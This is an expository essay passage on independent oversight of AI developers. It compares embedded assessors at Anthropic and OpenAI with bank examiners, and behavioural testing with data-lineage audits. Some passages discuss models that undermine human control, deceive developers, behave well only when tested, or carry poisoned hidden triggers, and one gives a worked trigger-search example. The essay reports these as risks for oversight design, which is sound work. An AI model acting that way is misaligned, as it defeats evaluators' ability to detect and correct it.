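Banks rated themselves generously, so developers should not be the only judges of their own records. Under New York's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. Government examiners are more independent, but AI regulators have few people who know how a training pipeline works. In the second half of 2026, two developers began letting outside assessors work inside the company.

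#### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving this access to a team from METR, a donation-funded non-profit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

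In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work began on 12 August, before Amodei's promise, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

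METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

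#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations examine different subjects:

- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months at the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice.
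- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment, and OpenAI has to approve the staff it sends.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

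Apollo plans to publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will disclose which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes to that committee. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

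That is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to employees matters particularly for lineage, because bank inspectors sometimes found surprising differences between what they saw on site and what banks had told them. An assessor who sees only files could miss similar problems at a developer.

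#### How do they compare with bank examiners?

Large American banks have government examiners who work at their offices for years at a time.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| Scope | Anything relevant to the bank's safety | Risks from its models | Agreed subjects |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, after redactions | Mostly public, after redactions |
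| If the company withholds something | Orders and fines | METR can disclose redactions | Some assessors can disclose refusals |

Unlike bank examiners, the assessors can't compel a company to act, though they can publish some of what they find, which examiners usually can't. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat the assessors as a substitute for a regulator. But examiners can also grow too close to their banks, and legal powers help only if supervisors use them in time. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 but had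 not made the bank fix them soon enough.

The assessors' published tasks don't include checking data lineage, although OpenAI gives them access to some training data where their work requires it. They could run a fire drill with little extra access. The best arrangement would probably combine the two models. The regulator would write the drill and choose the assessor, a levy on developers would pay for it, and the assessor would be free to publish the result. The main weakness of this arrangement is a shortage of qualified people. METR already works inside both companies, so a few small organisations could end up checking the whole industry.

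### Should regulators test behaviour instead?

There is a case for skipping data lineage in AI audits and testing the finished model instead. Most people care about what a model does, and a developer with perfect data records can still release a dangerous model. Data that looks harmless can make a model misbehave, and attribution methods cannot yet reliably trace an answer to its source. Outsiders can test a finished model without seeing trade secrets, and different testers can repeat the same test.

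But behavioural tests have gaps too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Cotra adds that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to pass such tests.

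Testing can also miss hidden triggers. Suppose an attacker has poisoned a model so that it gives harmful advice only when a prompt contains one phrase out of a million. A tester who tries 10,000 of those phrases at random has a 1% chance of finding the trigger.

| Problem | Lineage | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated book in the training data | Finds it, if the developer logged the source correctly | Usually misses it unless the model repeats the text |
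| Poisoned dataset with a hidden trigger | Lists the affected versions once someone suspects the dataset | Misses it unless the tester happens on the trigger |
| Model that flatters its users | Misses it | Finds it |
| Model that behaves well only when tested | Misses it | May miss it |
| Developer that ignores its own safety alarms | Misses it | Misses it |

A regulator that can use only one approach to dangerous behaviour should choose testing, because such behaviour often can't be traced to a known dataset. It needs lineage for copyright, privacy and illegal images, because those questions are about the data itself. Lineage can also narrow down the cause of a problem that tests reveal. That requires enough lineage to pass the fire drill, but not an explanation of every answer.

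### Small developers and outdated tests

Record-keeping has a fixed cost, which takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If it requires half of one engineer's time, and that half costs €60,000 a year, the cost is 3% of revenue for a company with sales of €2 million and 0.0003% for one with sales of €20 billion. For a similar reason, American lawmakers exempted small companies from audits of their financial controls.

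Fully exempting small firms would work badly for AI because large developers use those firms' datasets and models. If a small firm keeps no records, a large developer that uses its work cannot complete its own. It would be better to require some records from every developer and more from the largest. Every developer could attach a short, machine-readable file to each release that lists its datasets and the models it built on. Websites such as Hugging Face could generate most of this file automatically. Only developers whose models have more than, say, a million users would face fire drills, while smaller ones would have 20 working days to answer a notice about a real problem.

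The Basel Committee likewise advises supervisors to apply rules to banks proportionately, but to explain how they do so. A threshold based on the number of users would still miss a small company with a very dangerous model, which is another reason to keep behavioural tests.

A precise rule can also lock developers into a poor method. If a law passed in 2027 required a certain kind of hash chain, developers might have to maintain it long after something better existed. The fire drill mostly avoids this problem because it tests the answer and lets developers choose how to produce it.

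Even a well-chosen question can become outdated. Cesarano and Monperrus describe pipelines that feed users' requests and ratings back into training. If a developer updated its model every night from the day's conversations, it would have 365 versions a year, and asking "which versions used this dataset?" would be much less useful. The regulator could review the test every three years, give a year's notice of changes and keep it unchanged between reviews. Developers would sometimes have to pass a slightly outdated test, but that is easier to plan for than a standard that rises whenever examiners learn something new.
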